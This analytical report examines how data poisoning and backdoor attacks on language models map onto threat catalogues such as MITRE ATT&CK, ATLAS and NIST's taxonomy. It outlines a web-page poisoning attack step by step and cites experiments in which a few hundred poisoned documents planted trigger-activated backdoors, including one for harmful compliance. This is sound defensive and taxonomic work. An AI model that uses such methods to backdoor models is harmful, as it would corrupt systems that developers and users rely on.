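# Representing data poisoning and other machine learning attacks in general threat taxonomies

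## Data poisoning, threat taxonomies and the test of a faithful mapping

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes or adds training examples so that the finished machine learning model behaves as the attacker wants. A threat taxonomy is a shared catalogue of attacks, sorted under agreed names, which security teams use to write up incidents, compare reports and check what their defences cover. The best known is ATT&CK, which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, compiled largely from accounts of intrusions into computer networks. MITRE has since built related catalogues of attacks on AI systems (ATLAS) and of defences (D3FEND), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its own classification.

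Teams that use several of these catalogues rely on mappings, which state that an entry in one corresponds in some way to an entry in another. Poisoning is hard both to describe in an entry and to map between catalogues, because the attacker may never enter the victim's network and the damage appears only after somebody else has trained a model and deployed it.

### How poisoning works

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model, uses a formula called a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labeled "spam" or "not spam". For a large language model, the first and biggest stage (pretraining) uses plain text, and the task is to predict the next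 token, which is a word or part of one. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Once they deploy it, the parameters usually stay fixed while people use it.

Pretraining text comes largely from the public web because no other source is large enough. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Anyone can publish a web page, and no developer reads that much text, so an attacker could add poisoned text to the training data without being noticed.

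NIST defines data poisoning by what the attacker controls, namely a subset of the training data in which they insert or modify samples. The attacker's goal varies. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance until nobody can rely on it. In an early example from 2008, attackers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to reject real messages. Such attacks tend to be noticed because the model's ordinary accuracy drops.

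Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of inputs that the attacker chose in advance and leaves the rest alone. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the input at the time of use, to present it.

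"Clean-label" describes a limit on the attacker, not a further kind of poisoning. A clean-label attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. For instance, anyone may submit a file to a threat intelligence service whose data trains malware classifiers, but the service labels the file using antivirus signatures. Such an attacker may still pursue general degradation, a targeted error or a backdoor, though a clean-label backdoor typically requires more poisoned samples. In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sensibly classify attacks by what the attacker alters (labels, inputs or both) and, separately, by goal. A catalogue that treats "clean-label" and "backdoor" as mutually exclusive categories has no good place for a clean-label backdoor.

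Data poisoning and model poisoning can produce the same backdoor. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly, for example by offering a doctored pretrained model for download or by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model. Retraining from scratch on the same data removes a backdoor that the attacker wrote into the weights, but it can recreate one that came from poisoned data.

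The other neighbouring attack uses documents that a model retrieves while answering. Many deployed systems search a collection or the web for relevant text and add it to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can edit those documents can insert instructions into them. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability "resource control" and separate it from control of training data. The distinction is sound because resource control leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Once the operator removes the document, later queries no longer retrieve it, whereas deleting a poisoned page after training leaves the model poisoned. The description "a malicious web page" is not enough to identify an attack, because one company's crawler may collect the page for training while another company's assistant fetches it to answer a question.

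### The running example

One attack will serve for comparing all the catalogues. It runs as follows.

1. An attacker publishes web pages in which a trigger phrase stands next to text of the kind the model should later produce.
2. A developer's crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, collects them along with everything else.
3. The developer trains a language model on the collection.
4. The developer releases the model, which behaves normally in ordinary use.
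5. Somebody enters the trigger phrase, and the model produces the planted behaviour.

The attacker acts at step 1 and perhaps at step 5. Everything in between is the developer's own routine work.

Earlier work on pretraining measured the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data, assuming an attacker who controls, say, 0.1% of it. That is a forbidding amount for a large model, since 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter, as is standard practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned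 document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data somewhat and used three random seeds per configuration, training 72 models in total.

They measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents amount to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

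The pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German by resuming the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned samples remained the dominant factor in the fine-tuning attack's success even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

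These figures make the example realistic in size, but the experiments do not cover all five steps. The researchers placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. They rely on 2023 work by Carlini and colleagues to claim that an outsider could do the same. That work argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or roughly 0.27% of a widely used public training set. This is more than a thousand times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the estimate could be much too high and still be enough. A more serious gap lies between steps 3 and 4. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through before release, and they state that they have not shown a successful attack from end to end. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the English-to-German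 backdoor. The results from four model sizes also do not prove that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models many times larger.

Documented cases from outside the laboratory look rather different. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the VirusTotal file-scanning service. In all three, the developers kept updating their models on new outside input after release, which the attackers relied on. None is a backdoor planted through pretraining text. This is a large caveat for estimating risk, but it matters less for examining taxonomies, since an entry should describe an attack correctly however often the attack succeeds. It will still matter for any catalogue whose editors admit only attacks they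 have seen happen.

### Tactic, technique, sub-technique, procedure

ATT&CK and the catalogues modelled on it describe an attack at several levels of detail. In an ordinary intrusion, for example, a criminal group might try to get into a company's network by emailing an accounts clerk a false invoice. The attached file runs malicious code when the clerk opens it.

The tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, which MITRE calls the "why" of the step in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Here the goal is a first foothold, which ATT&CK lists as Initial Access. The technique is the "how", in this case Phishing. A sub-technique is a more specific form of the technique. Spearphishing Attachment, for example, covers targeted emails with a harmful file, while harmful links fall under a separate sub-technique. The procedure is what this particular group did, with this invoice and this file. MITRE uses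 procedures to document real use, so they appear on ATT&CK pages as examples under a technique, not as a separate category.

The levels do not always nest neatly. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalogue's design document, allows a technique to serve several tactics but gives each sub-technique exactly one parent technique. A procedure can involve many techniques. In the document's example, an intruder uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into a system process and copy passwords out of its memory. The catalogue divides this single action into three behaviours. Anyone who writes up an incident in ATT&CK therefore has to split it into separate entries, and the explanation of how one step made another possible appears in the analyst's report, not in the entries.

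Each entry also has a fixed form. Besides a description, Strom and colleagues require a platform (the system in which the adversary operates) and a data source (the log or sensor that could reveal the behaviour), and there is a field for detection advice. An analyst can easily fill these in for the false invoice. The platform is the clerk's Windows computer, and the data sources are the records kept by the mail server and the computer. It is much less clear what to write for the poisoned web page.

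The levels also determine how much detail to expect. A technique entry can omit the attacker's use of 250 documents and a gibberish payload, since those details belong at the procedure level. But it should include the fact that the attack works through training, because that holds for every instance.

### Five relations between entries

Mappings between catalogues are often less informative than they look. In NIST's guidance, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) complain that many existing mappings never state how the two concepts are related. A reader told that one standard's control on identity governance "maps to" another's control on account management cannot tell whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. Their remedies include five relations from set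 theory: equal, subset of, superset of, intersects with and no relationship.

To apply these to attacks, we treat each entry as the set of all actual or possible attacks that fit its description. If the two sets, *A* and *B*, are both non-empty, exactly one of the following holds.

| Relation of *A* to *B* | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every attack in *A* is in *B*, and the reverse (*A* = *B*) | "Untargeted" poisoning in Zhao and colleagues; "availability" poisoning in Vassilev and colleagues |
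| Narrower | Every attack in *A* is in *B*, and *B* has others (*A* ⊂ *B*) | Spearphishing Attachment; Phishing |
| Broader | Every attack in *B* is in *A*, and *A* has others (*A* ⊃ *B*) | Data poisoning; backdoor poisoning through training data |
| Overlapping | Some attacks are in both, and each has others | Data poisoning; planting a backdoor by any means |
| Unrelated | No attack is in both (*A* ∩ *B* = ∅) | Availability poisoning; membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data |

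Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but some data poisoning, such as the spam-filter attack, plants no backdoor, and some backdoors come from tampering with weights or training code. A mapping that treats either entry as a special case of the other is therefore false.

The direction of the relations can also be misread. Scarfone and colleagues call *A* a subset of *B* if *B* contains everything that *A* does and more. A description of backdoor poisoning contains everything in a description of data poisoning and adds a trigger, so comparing the text can make data poisoning look like the subset. But the added condition excludes some attacks, so backdoor poisoning covers fewer cases and is the actual subset. Comparing the attacks each category covers, rather than the conditions in its description, removes the ambiguity.

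Comparing entries as sets of attacks also keeps similar wording from deciding how they are related. Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to state whether they compared two concepts by wording, by meaning or by the result of carrying them out, and show that the choice can change the relation. For example, two NIST requirements on managing credentials are identical except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals" and a few words are in a different order. They only overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two documents use the two words for the same people. Sets of attacks are compared by meaning, which takes judgement, and two competent analysts may disagree about which attacks a vaguely worded entry covers.

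### Five properties of a faithful entry

A mapping can give the correct relation between an attack and a taxonomy entry and still lose most of the detail about the attack. For example, backdoor poisoning through training data is correctly mapped as narrower than a hypothetical entry called "tampering with data". But an analyst who follows that mapping may reach a page with nothing about training, triggers or models. A second test is therefore needed to check how much of the attack the entry's description retains.

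This report uses its own test, which does not come from MITRE or NIST. The test is whether an entry keeps five properties of the attack: where the act happens, learning as the mechanism, the delay between act and effect, the attacker's aim, and what a defender could observe. An entry keeps a property if someone who had read only that entry could state the property correctly. A mapping keeps a property if the entry it leads to does.

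In the running example, the act happens on a public web page, on a server that neither the developer nor the users run. If an entry locates the act inside the victim's systems, investigators will search the victim's access logs and find only normal crawler activity. Other cases begin closer to the developer. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers might infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say the feasibility of this is less well studied. A general entry on data poisoning should therefore allow for both places, and an entry on web-scale poisoning should specify the web as the location.

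Poisoning differs from ordinary falsification of records because it works through learning. If an intruder changes an account balance in a database, the balance is wrong at once, and a program that reads it gets exactly what the intruder wrote. A poisoned document works only through its small influence on the model's parameters during training, in competition with billions of other tokens. Whether the attack succeeds depends partly on the number of poisoned documents, as the different results with 100 and 250 documents show. An administrator can restore the database from a backup, but a developer who finds the poisoned pages still has to retrain the model or try to train the behaviour away.

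The delay is related to the mechanism but seems to add information, since poisoning can also take effect quickly. The chatbot Tay updated on user messages in real time, and its users ruined it within a day. In the running example, a crawl, a training run and a release come between the act and the first possible effect, and the backdoor then stays inactive until its trigger appears. By that time the original page may be offline. An investigator who assumes that the effect soon follows the cause will search the wrong period.

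The description needs to state the attacker's aim separately because it cannot be inferred from the method. Poisoned samples can make a model output gibberish, switch to German or help with harmful requests, and these aims differ greatly in seriousness. The name given to an aim can also mislead. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, yet the service keeps working for everyone who does not enter the trigger. Catalogues built on tactics face a further complication, since the immediate goal (getting a backdoor into the model) is distinct from whatever the attacker later does with it. A faithful entry gives at least the immediate goal.

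What a defender can observe changes over the course of the attack. The poisoned pages are present in the collected text, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that detecting poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult. If a dataset's publisher provides cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file, a developer can detect a page whose content somebody has swapped since the publisher listed it. A page that was malicious from the start will still match its hash. After training, the results of standard evaluations look normal because the test questions do not contain the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the models behaved normally even when given phrases similar to the trigger. The clearest sign comes last, when the trigger produces strange output, which a technique called poison forensics can trace back to the training samples responsible.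 A taxonomy entry that preserves what a defender could observe must therefore direct defenders to the training corpus and the model's behaviour, not only to network logs and process records.

Some of the five losses are worse than others. An analyst can often recover a missing aim from the incident report, but a reader who doesn't know that training was involved has no reason to look for the delay or inspect the corpus. The one-line entry "the adversary inserts malicious content into data that an organisation uses" is true of the running example, but it loses the mechanism, delay and aim, and leaves the place unclear. Adding "to train a model" would restore the mechanism and give the reader a reason to check the training data, though the delay would still need its own sentence.

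## Describing a poisoning attack with ATT&CK alone

ATT&CK began as a tool for exercises on MITRE's own corporate network. From 2010 MITRE ran part of that network as a "living lab", where one team imitated known hacking groups and another tried to detect them in sensor records, assuming that the intruder was already inside. Both teams needed an organised list of what real intruders do. Strom and colleagues date the first version of ATT&CK, which mainly covered Windows machines, to September 2013. MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. In version 20, the Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

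This origin largely explains why ATT&CK describes some data poisoning attacks better than others. The catalogue has entries for nearly everything an attacker does when breaking into a developer's network and altering the training data there, but the entries fit badly when the attacker only publishes web pages. This section considers only the general entries, which were written for any computer system, and not the AI techniques that MITRE has added since 2024.

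### What MITRE admits

ATT&CK can include a technique even when there is no evidence that attackers have used it, although MITRE (2026) describes the framework as "grounded in real-world observations". Strom and colleagues sort the evidence for a behaviour into four grades. "Reported" means that public sources describe its use in real attacks. "Reported, non-public" means that the accounts of its use are private, but the technique is publicly known. "Underreported" behaviour is probably in use, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share. "Unreported" behaviour has no evidence of use. This grade includes new methods published by researchers, and MITRE may admit one at its discretion if it looks useful to attackers and they seem likely to adopt it.

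The scarcity of recorded real poisoning attacks is therefore not an absolute bar, but scope is a bigger obstacle. Strom and colleagues say that applying the ATT&CK method to a new field does not always produce an ATT&CK model. It doesn't if hardly anyone has intelligence about real attackers in the field (their example is building automation), or if the field has little to do with network intrusions (their example is AMITT, a catalogue of misinformation campaigns). Poisoning through public web pages comes close to failing on both counts, since few cases are known and the attacker doesn't break into anything.

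A behaviour that meets these criteria may still not get its own entry. The editors compare it with existing techniques by objective, actions, users and requirements, and by how defenders detect and prevent it. If it is not conceptually different in how attackers carry it out or how defenders respond, they add it to an existing entry. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form that fails to filter them. It is extremely common, but its many forms call for much the same detection and the same careful programming, so the editors made it a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. Process injection, which means running malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running, got its own technique because its core behaviour differs enough from related methods and detecting it requires live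 data on running processes.

### Poisoning through web pages

In the running example, the attacker first finds somewhere to publish. MITRE ATT&CK's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) (T1583) covers adversaries who "buy, lease, rent, or obtain infrastructure that can be used during targeting". This technique only partly overlaps with the publishing step, because some poisoners will buy a domain but others will edit a page that somebody else hosts, and most people who buy domains for an attack have no interest in training data.

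MITRE ATT&CK's sub-technique on domains comes close to describing a poisoning attack, since it mentions attackers who take over expired domains that defenders already trust. A poisoner could take over the expired domain of a site that crawlers have long visited, and the public registration records that MITRE recommends watching might show a developer that the site had a new owner. But the purposes listed in the entry are phishing, infecting visitors' computers and controlling machines already infected. A developer's security team reading it would look for domains that imitate the company's name, which a poisoner doesn't need.

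Putting the trigger text online corresponds to MITRE ATT&CK's *Stage Capabilities* (2021) (T1608), in which adversaries "upload, install, or otherwise set up capabilities that can be used during targeting". It is a special case of this technique if a page of text counts as a capability, which is a generous reading because the word normally refers to malware, tools and the like. ATLAS's own version of the technique explicitly mentions poisoned datasets, so its editors evidently thought they were worth including.

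Both techniques belong to Resource Development, the MITRE ATT&CK tactic for preparations such as setting up servers and accounts. Their required platform field is set to "PRE", meaning activity before any compromise. The analyst can use them to record the poisoned web page, and they correctly place the act outside the victim's network. MITRE also correctly warns that much staging happens where the target cannot see it, and suggests that defenders concentrate on later stages, such as when the attacker gains access. But in the running example the attacker never breaks in, because the developer's own crawler fetches the page. A defender who waits for a break-in will still have detected nothing when the model is trained and released.

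The next candidate is MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) (T1195), which applies when adversaries "manipulate products or product delivery mechanisms prior to receipt by a final consumer". Whether this covers the running example depends on what counts as the product. A web page is hardly a product that a developer receives from a supplier, but the finished model is a product, and the attacker has manipulated it before the developer's customers get it. If the model is the product, the running example is a special case of this technique. Data poisoning in general only overlaps with it, because poisoning can also happen after release, as when Twitter users corrupted the chatbot Tay after Microsoft had put it into service.

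The entry's details concern software and hardware. MITRE lists nine points at which an attacker can interfere, including development tools, source code, update channels and equipment shipments, but not training data. The entry's tactic is Initial Access, which means gaining a foothold in the victim's network. A model that produces gibberish or switches to German does not provide one. MITRE advises defenders to look for packages from unusual sources, signatures or hashes that do not match, and newly installed programs that start unexpected processes on their first run. A poisoned model passes all of these checks because the developer signs it and distributes it in the normal way, and it runs like any other model. MITRE also recommends that developers lock third-party components to specific versions, which in this case would preserve the backdoor.

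In November 2026, MITRE ATT&CK expanded its sub-technique on software dependencies and development tools to include "skill files", which are written instructions that an AI coding agent loads when it needs them. According to the revised entry, such files may escape scanners because they contain natural language. ATT&CK therefore now covers supply-chain attacks that use harmful text as well as code. Using a skill file this way differs from data poisoning, however, because the agent reads the file while working, as in attacks on retrieved documents, and no model learns from it.

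MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Manipulation* (2020) (T1565) comes closest to poisoning in name and definition, but the rest of the entry rules out the running example. It defines the technique as one in which adversaries "insert, delete, or manipulate data in order to influence external outcomes or hide activity", which may affect an organisation's decisions. On wording alone, poisoning could be read as a special case of this. However, the platforms, meaning the systems in which the adversary operates, are Linux, Windows and macOS. The real-world case is FIN13, a criminal group that inserted fraudulent transactions into networks it had already broken into. The countermeasures are encryption, file permissions, network separation and backups, all of which protect data that the victim holds.

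The sub-techniques do not fit either. MITRE ATT&CK uses Transmitted Data Manipulation only for attackers who intercept data in transit and change it, but a crawler receives the poisoned page exactly as its owner published it. Stored Data Manipulation concerns data at rest, and the attacker in the running example never touches the developer's storage. The running example may resemble Data Manipulation in wording, but the attacks are unrelated. A looser reading, on which publishing a page inserts data into the web as a whole, would also cover almost any false statement online whose author hoped to influence somebody.

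Training and release have no entry because ATT&CK techniques describe what an adversary does, and the developer performs both of these steps. A sequence of ATT&CK techniques therefore cannot include the training step that turns a harmless-looking page into a backdoor.

The final step, entering the trigger, is also hard to describe in ATT&CK. If an innocent user types the phrase by chance, there is again no adversary to describe. If the attacker types it, the closest general technique is Exploit Public-Facing Application, which covers SQL injection. But that technique involves getting into a system through a flaw in its software, while the attacker here uses the chat window as intended and gains no access to the machine behind it.

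Analysts may apply several techniques to the same behaviour, so a write-up could list all of these together. Strom and colleagues apply two to web traffic on an unusual port, one for the protocol and one for the port. Combining them works because each adds a fact. For the web attack, Stage Capabilities adds the place, and Supply Chain Compromise adds that the damage passes from a developer to its customers. But the combined description would still leave out training, because none of these techniques mentions it.

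### Poisoning by an intruder

Suppose instead that the attacker has stolen an employee's password. He logs in to the developer's network, finds the folder of training documents and adds a few hundred of his own. A month later, the developer trains a model on the folder, and that model could have the same backdoor as the one in the running example.

ATT&CK suits this version well. The login is Valid Accounts, a technique that covers local, network-wide and cloud accounts. Looking around belongs to the Discovery tactic. Deleting files to cover his tracks has its own entry, which Strom and colleagues placed under Defense Evasion, separate from deleting files to cause damage. (In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for version 19.) Each entry also gives the security team useful information. For Valid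 Accounts, Strom and colleagues advise collecting data on account use but caution that a login alone should rarely set off an alarm, since employees log in all day.

The alteration is Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001). MITRE ATT&CK defines it in nearly the same words as its parent technique, but restricts it to "data at rest", which can include databases, office files and custom formats. A folder of training documents clearly qualifies, so this step is a narrower case of the entry. The detection advice is sound and would have a defender watching the right folder. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Data Manipulation* (2025) recommends linking unusual file changes with suspicious programs or commands. This could reveal which account added the documents and when. It could also miss the attack, because training collections change constantly and an intruder who uses the regular upload tool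 will look like a legitimate user.

The Stored Data Manipulation entry doesn't cover the month between the intrusion and the training run, or what happens to the documents after that. If the developer has followed its advice on backups, a clean copy lets them identify and remove the documents the intruder added. But they would also need to find out which models they trained between the alteration and the repair, and nothing in the entry would prompt an investigator to check this.

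An example on the same page comes close to filling the gap. Intruders used malicious software called SUNSPOT against SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software called Orion. SUNSPOT saved a copy of one of Orion's source code files and replaced the original with a malicious file of the same name, so that the malicious code "could be compiled within Orion software". Compiling turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Here too, an intruder changed a stored file, and the company's routine work carried the change into a finished product. A similar example with a model in place of Orion would be enough to show readers of the entry that tampering with stored data can cause damage later and somewhere else.

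SUNSPOT resembles data poisoning in its delayed effect and its route through the victim's own production process, but not in its mechanism. A compiler faithfully translates the malicious file into instructions that an expert can find and read in the program. A poisoned document leaves nothing as readable in the model's parameters, and it may not produce the backdoor at all.

The table compares the entries with the five properties. "In part" means a reader could correctly state some, but not all, of the property.

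| ATT&CK entry | Attack | Relation of the step to the entry | Place | Mechanism | Delay | Aim | What a defender can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire Infrastructure (T1583) | Web pages | Overlapping | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | In part (domain records) |
| Stage Capabilities (T1608) | Web pages | Narrower, if text is a "capability" | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | In part (little visible to the target) |
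| Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Web pages | Narrower, if the model is the "product" | In part | Lost | In part | Lost | Lost |
| Data Manipulation (T1565) | Web pages | Unrelated | Lost | Lost | Lost | In part | Lost |
| Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) | Intruder | Narrower | Kept | Lost | Lost | In part | In part (file changes) |

The difference between the two attacks matters to teams that measure their "coverage", the share of ATT&CK techniques they can detect or prevent. A developer with good file monitoring can fairly claim some coverage of Data Manipulation (T1565). That monitoring might catch the intruder, but it would not catch the web pages, because they arrive through the approved crawler. Strom and colleagues foresaw the general problem and ask anyone who claims coverage of a technique to explain which procedures they mean. A chart that only colours T1565 green does not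 show which procedures are covered.

ATT&CK is even harder to use when a developer discovers a backdoor and doesn't know how it got there. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to record a technique unless the evidence directly shows that the attacker used it or nothing else could explain what happened. A backdoor alone meets neither condition, since it could have come from a web page, an intruder or a doctored copy of the weights. Until the developer traces the source, they can record almost nothing about the poisoning in ATT&CK.

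### Whether general categories are enough

These gaps may not need fixing, because a model that gives wrong answers does the same harm whatever caused them, and security teams already have words for that harm. *Odyssey*, a MITRE technical report (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), makes a careful version of this case. It starts from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of flaws that make software insecure. These flaws vary widely, but their consequences fall into a few categories, such as unauthorised reading of data or a program that stops working properly.

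Winder and colleagues then assign each main attack on machine learning to these categories. Extracting private training data from a model counts as "read data". Feeding a model inputs that take unusually long to process counts as denial of service through resource consumption. Poisoning falls under two categories: the harm to the model is "modify data", and the harm to the system around it is "denial-of-service: unreliable execution", because software that relies on a badly trained model no longer works as expected.

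For some purposes this is the right level of description. A manager deciding whether a bank may let a model approve payments needs to know what a wrong approval would cost, and that cost is the same whether the model is poisoned or buggy. Winder and colleagues wrote for system designers with little knowledge of machine learning, who can start from familiar kinds of damage and learn the rest later. Adding an entry for every new cause also makes the catalogue larger and harder to use, which is one reason ATT&CK's editors reorganised it around sub-techniques in 2020.

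But Winder and colleagues' argument covers only consequences, and by their own account, attacks with equal consequences may not be equally easy to detect. They call attacks on machine learning "new and unique", and write that malware which indirectly changes a system's decisions is "substantially more difficult to recognize than abnormal execution behavior", which is what modern malware detectors look for.

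Attacks with the same consequence can need different remedies. Suppose a malware filter lets a dangerous file through. The attacker may have disguised the file so that a sound model misjudged it (evasion), or may have poisoned the filter's training data months earlier so that it accepts any file with a certain trigger. In CWE's terms, both result in a bypassed protection mechanism, but Winder and colleagues list that outcome only under evasion. After evasion, the operator should study the file and make the model more robust to such disguises. After poisoning, the operator has to find the bad samples and every model that learned from them. An operator cannot choose between these responses from a report that gives only the consequence.

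The category "modify data" fits the running example only loosely, even as a description of the attack's consequence. Winder and colleagues describe it as "the unauthorized change of content", which fits the intruder exactly. But the attacker in the running example changed only his own website, which he was entitled to do, and the developer chose to copy it.

ATT&CK's own editorial tests also support giving poisoning a separate entry. Strom and colleagues distinguish behaviours by how attackers carry them out, what they require, and how defenders detect and prevent them, rather than by the damage they cause. Poisoning requires somebody to train a model on the data. Detecting it means examining the training collection and the model's behaviour as well as file records, and undoing it can mean training again. By these tests it looks more like process injection, which has a separate entry, than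 SQL injection, which does not. The case for a separate entry is much stronger for the web pages than for the intruder. Adding a sentence about models trained on altered data to Stored Data Manipulation would fix most of the intruder's write-up, but no such sentence would make the web pages fit, because that technique covers tampering with the victim's own files.

General categories also tend to produce vague mappings. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, links the "Modify data" category in VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, to ATT&CK's Data Manipulation. It labels the link "related-to", which is hardly more informative than the bare "maps to" that Scarfone and colleagues criticised. An analyst who files a poisoned model under "Modify data" and follows the link will find advice on file permissions and backups, but nothing to indicate that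 the attack involves training.

### The 2022 proposal for an "AI/ML ATT&CK"

Some researchers concluded early that machine learning needed its own catalogue. *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli, 2023), a proposal first circulated in 2022, stated that ATT&CK, CWE and CAPEC (a MITRE catalogue of attack patterns) did not cover the security of AI systems. ATT&CK could already describe an intruder in a training folder quite well, so the claim was too broad, but it was about right for poisoning through web pages.

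They built their alternative, the "AI/ML ATT&CK", from academic literature. They searched two large computer science databases for papers from 2000 to 2021 and cut the 20,321 results to 860 by reading titles and abstracts. From these they compiled 102 attacks, 65 countermeasures and 105 software tools, and arranged them in decision trees so that engineers without security training could find the ones relevant to their system. They reported promising results from a small user study.

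Their description of poisoning keeps details that ATT&CK's general entries lose. The adversary undermines learning during training to change the system's behaviour when people later use it, which gives both the mechanism and the delay. Separate fields record how much the attacker knows about the model and whether the attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. However, the description doesn't record where the attack takes place. "Data injection" means adding malicious samples to the training set, and the entry would be the same whether they came from a public website or a stolen account.

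The work of Fazelnia and colleagues resembles ATT&CK mostly in name. Its evidence comes from papers rather than intrusions, so by the standard of Strom and colleagues it applies the ATT&CK method but is not an ATT&CK model. It also uses "tactic" for the attacker's approach, and lists poisoning as a tactic alongside evasion and the extraction of private information. In ATT&CK, a tactic is a goal, and poisoning would be a way of reaching one.

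Fazelnia and colleagues and ATT&CK both use the term "data manipulation", but their meanings only partly overlap, which can mislead anyone mapping between the two. Fazelnia and colleagues list it as one of four poisoning methods, along with injecting new samples, flipping labels, and changing the order in which the model sees the data. They use it to mean altering existing training samples. An intruder who edits stored training documents fits both this definition and ATT&CK's Data Manipulation entry. A thief who falsifies bank records fits only ATT&CK's entry, and someone who rewrites a public web page before a crawler collects it fits only the poisoning definition.

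## How ATT&CK has admitted AI techniques

MITRE's AI additions to ATT&CK first covered attackers who use AI, and later covered attacks on AI systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* describes a recent example of the first kind, which didn't require the utility to own any AI. The hackers used Anthropic's language model Claude to identify an industrial gateway at the utility, read the manufacturer's documentation and generate likely passwords, which they then tried on the gateway's login page. Data poisoning is an attack on the victim's own model, and the attacker may use no AI.

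Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK, released in October 2026, includes an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, which is probably the same campaign. In ATT&CK, a campaign entry records one operation and the techniques its attackers used. Most of the techniques in this entry need no new name. For example, trying likely passwords on many accounts has long been a sub-technique called Password Spraying, whether a person or an AI chooses the passwords.

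### Entries for attackers who use AI

The sub-technique Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) covers attackers who get access to AI tools. It belongs to Obtain Capabilities, the technique for acquiring things an attack will need, such as malware or stolen certificates. Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK, dated April 28, 2026, brought the Enterprise part to 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. Two of the new techniques cover what attackers do once they have AI tools.

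*Techniques*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog between ATT&CK versions 18 and 19, defines the techniques Query Public AI Services and Generate Content. The first covers attackers who ask a chatbot to research their victims, for instance to find out who works for whom or which suppliers a company uses. The second covers making text, images, audio or video for an attack, such as a phishing email or a fake profile photo. Hermes Codex, a security website, lists them as T1682 and T1683.

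Hermes Codex also describes Generate Content as the use of AI to produce such material. MITRE's definition is broader and covers content that attackers write by hand, commission or produce with AI tools. This definition fits MITRE's general approach as the security company Positive Technologies describes it in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026): the catalogue describes behaviour rather than tools, and AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. On this view, ATT&CK needs few special entries for attackers who use AI, because it already covers most of what they do.

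Generate Content also fills a small gap in the write-up of the running example, where the general entries covered hosting and publishing the poisoned pages but not writing them. The new sub-technique for written material covers text that attackers create "to support targeting and malicious operations", and MITRE excludes only code and scripts. Based on the wording alone, writing a poisoned page is a narrower case of this sub-technique.

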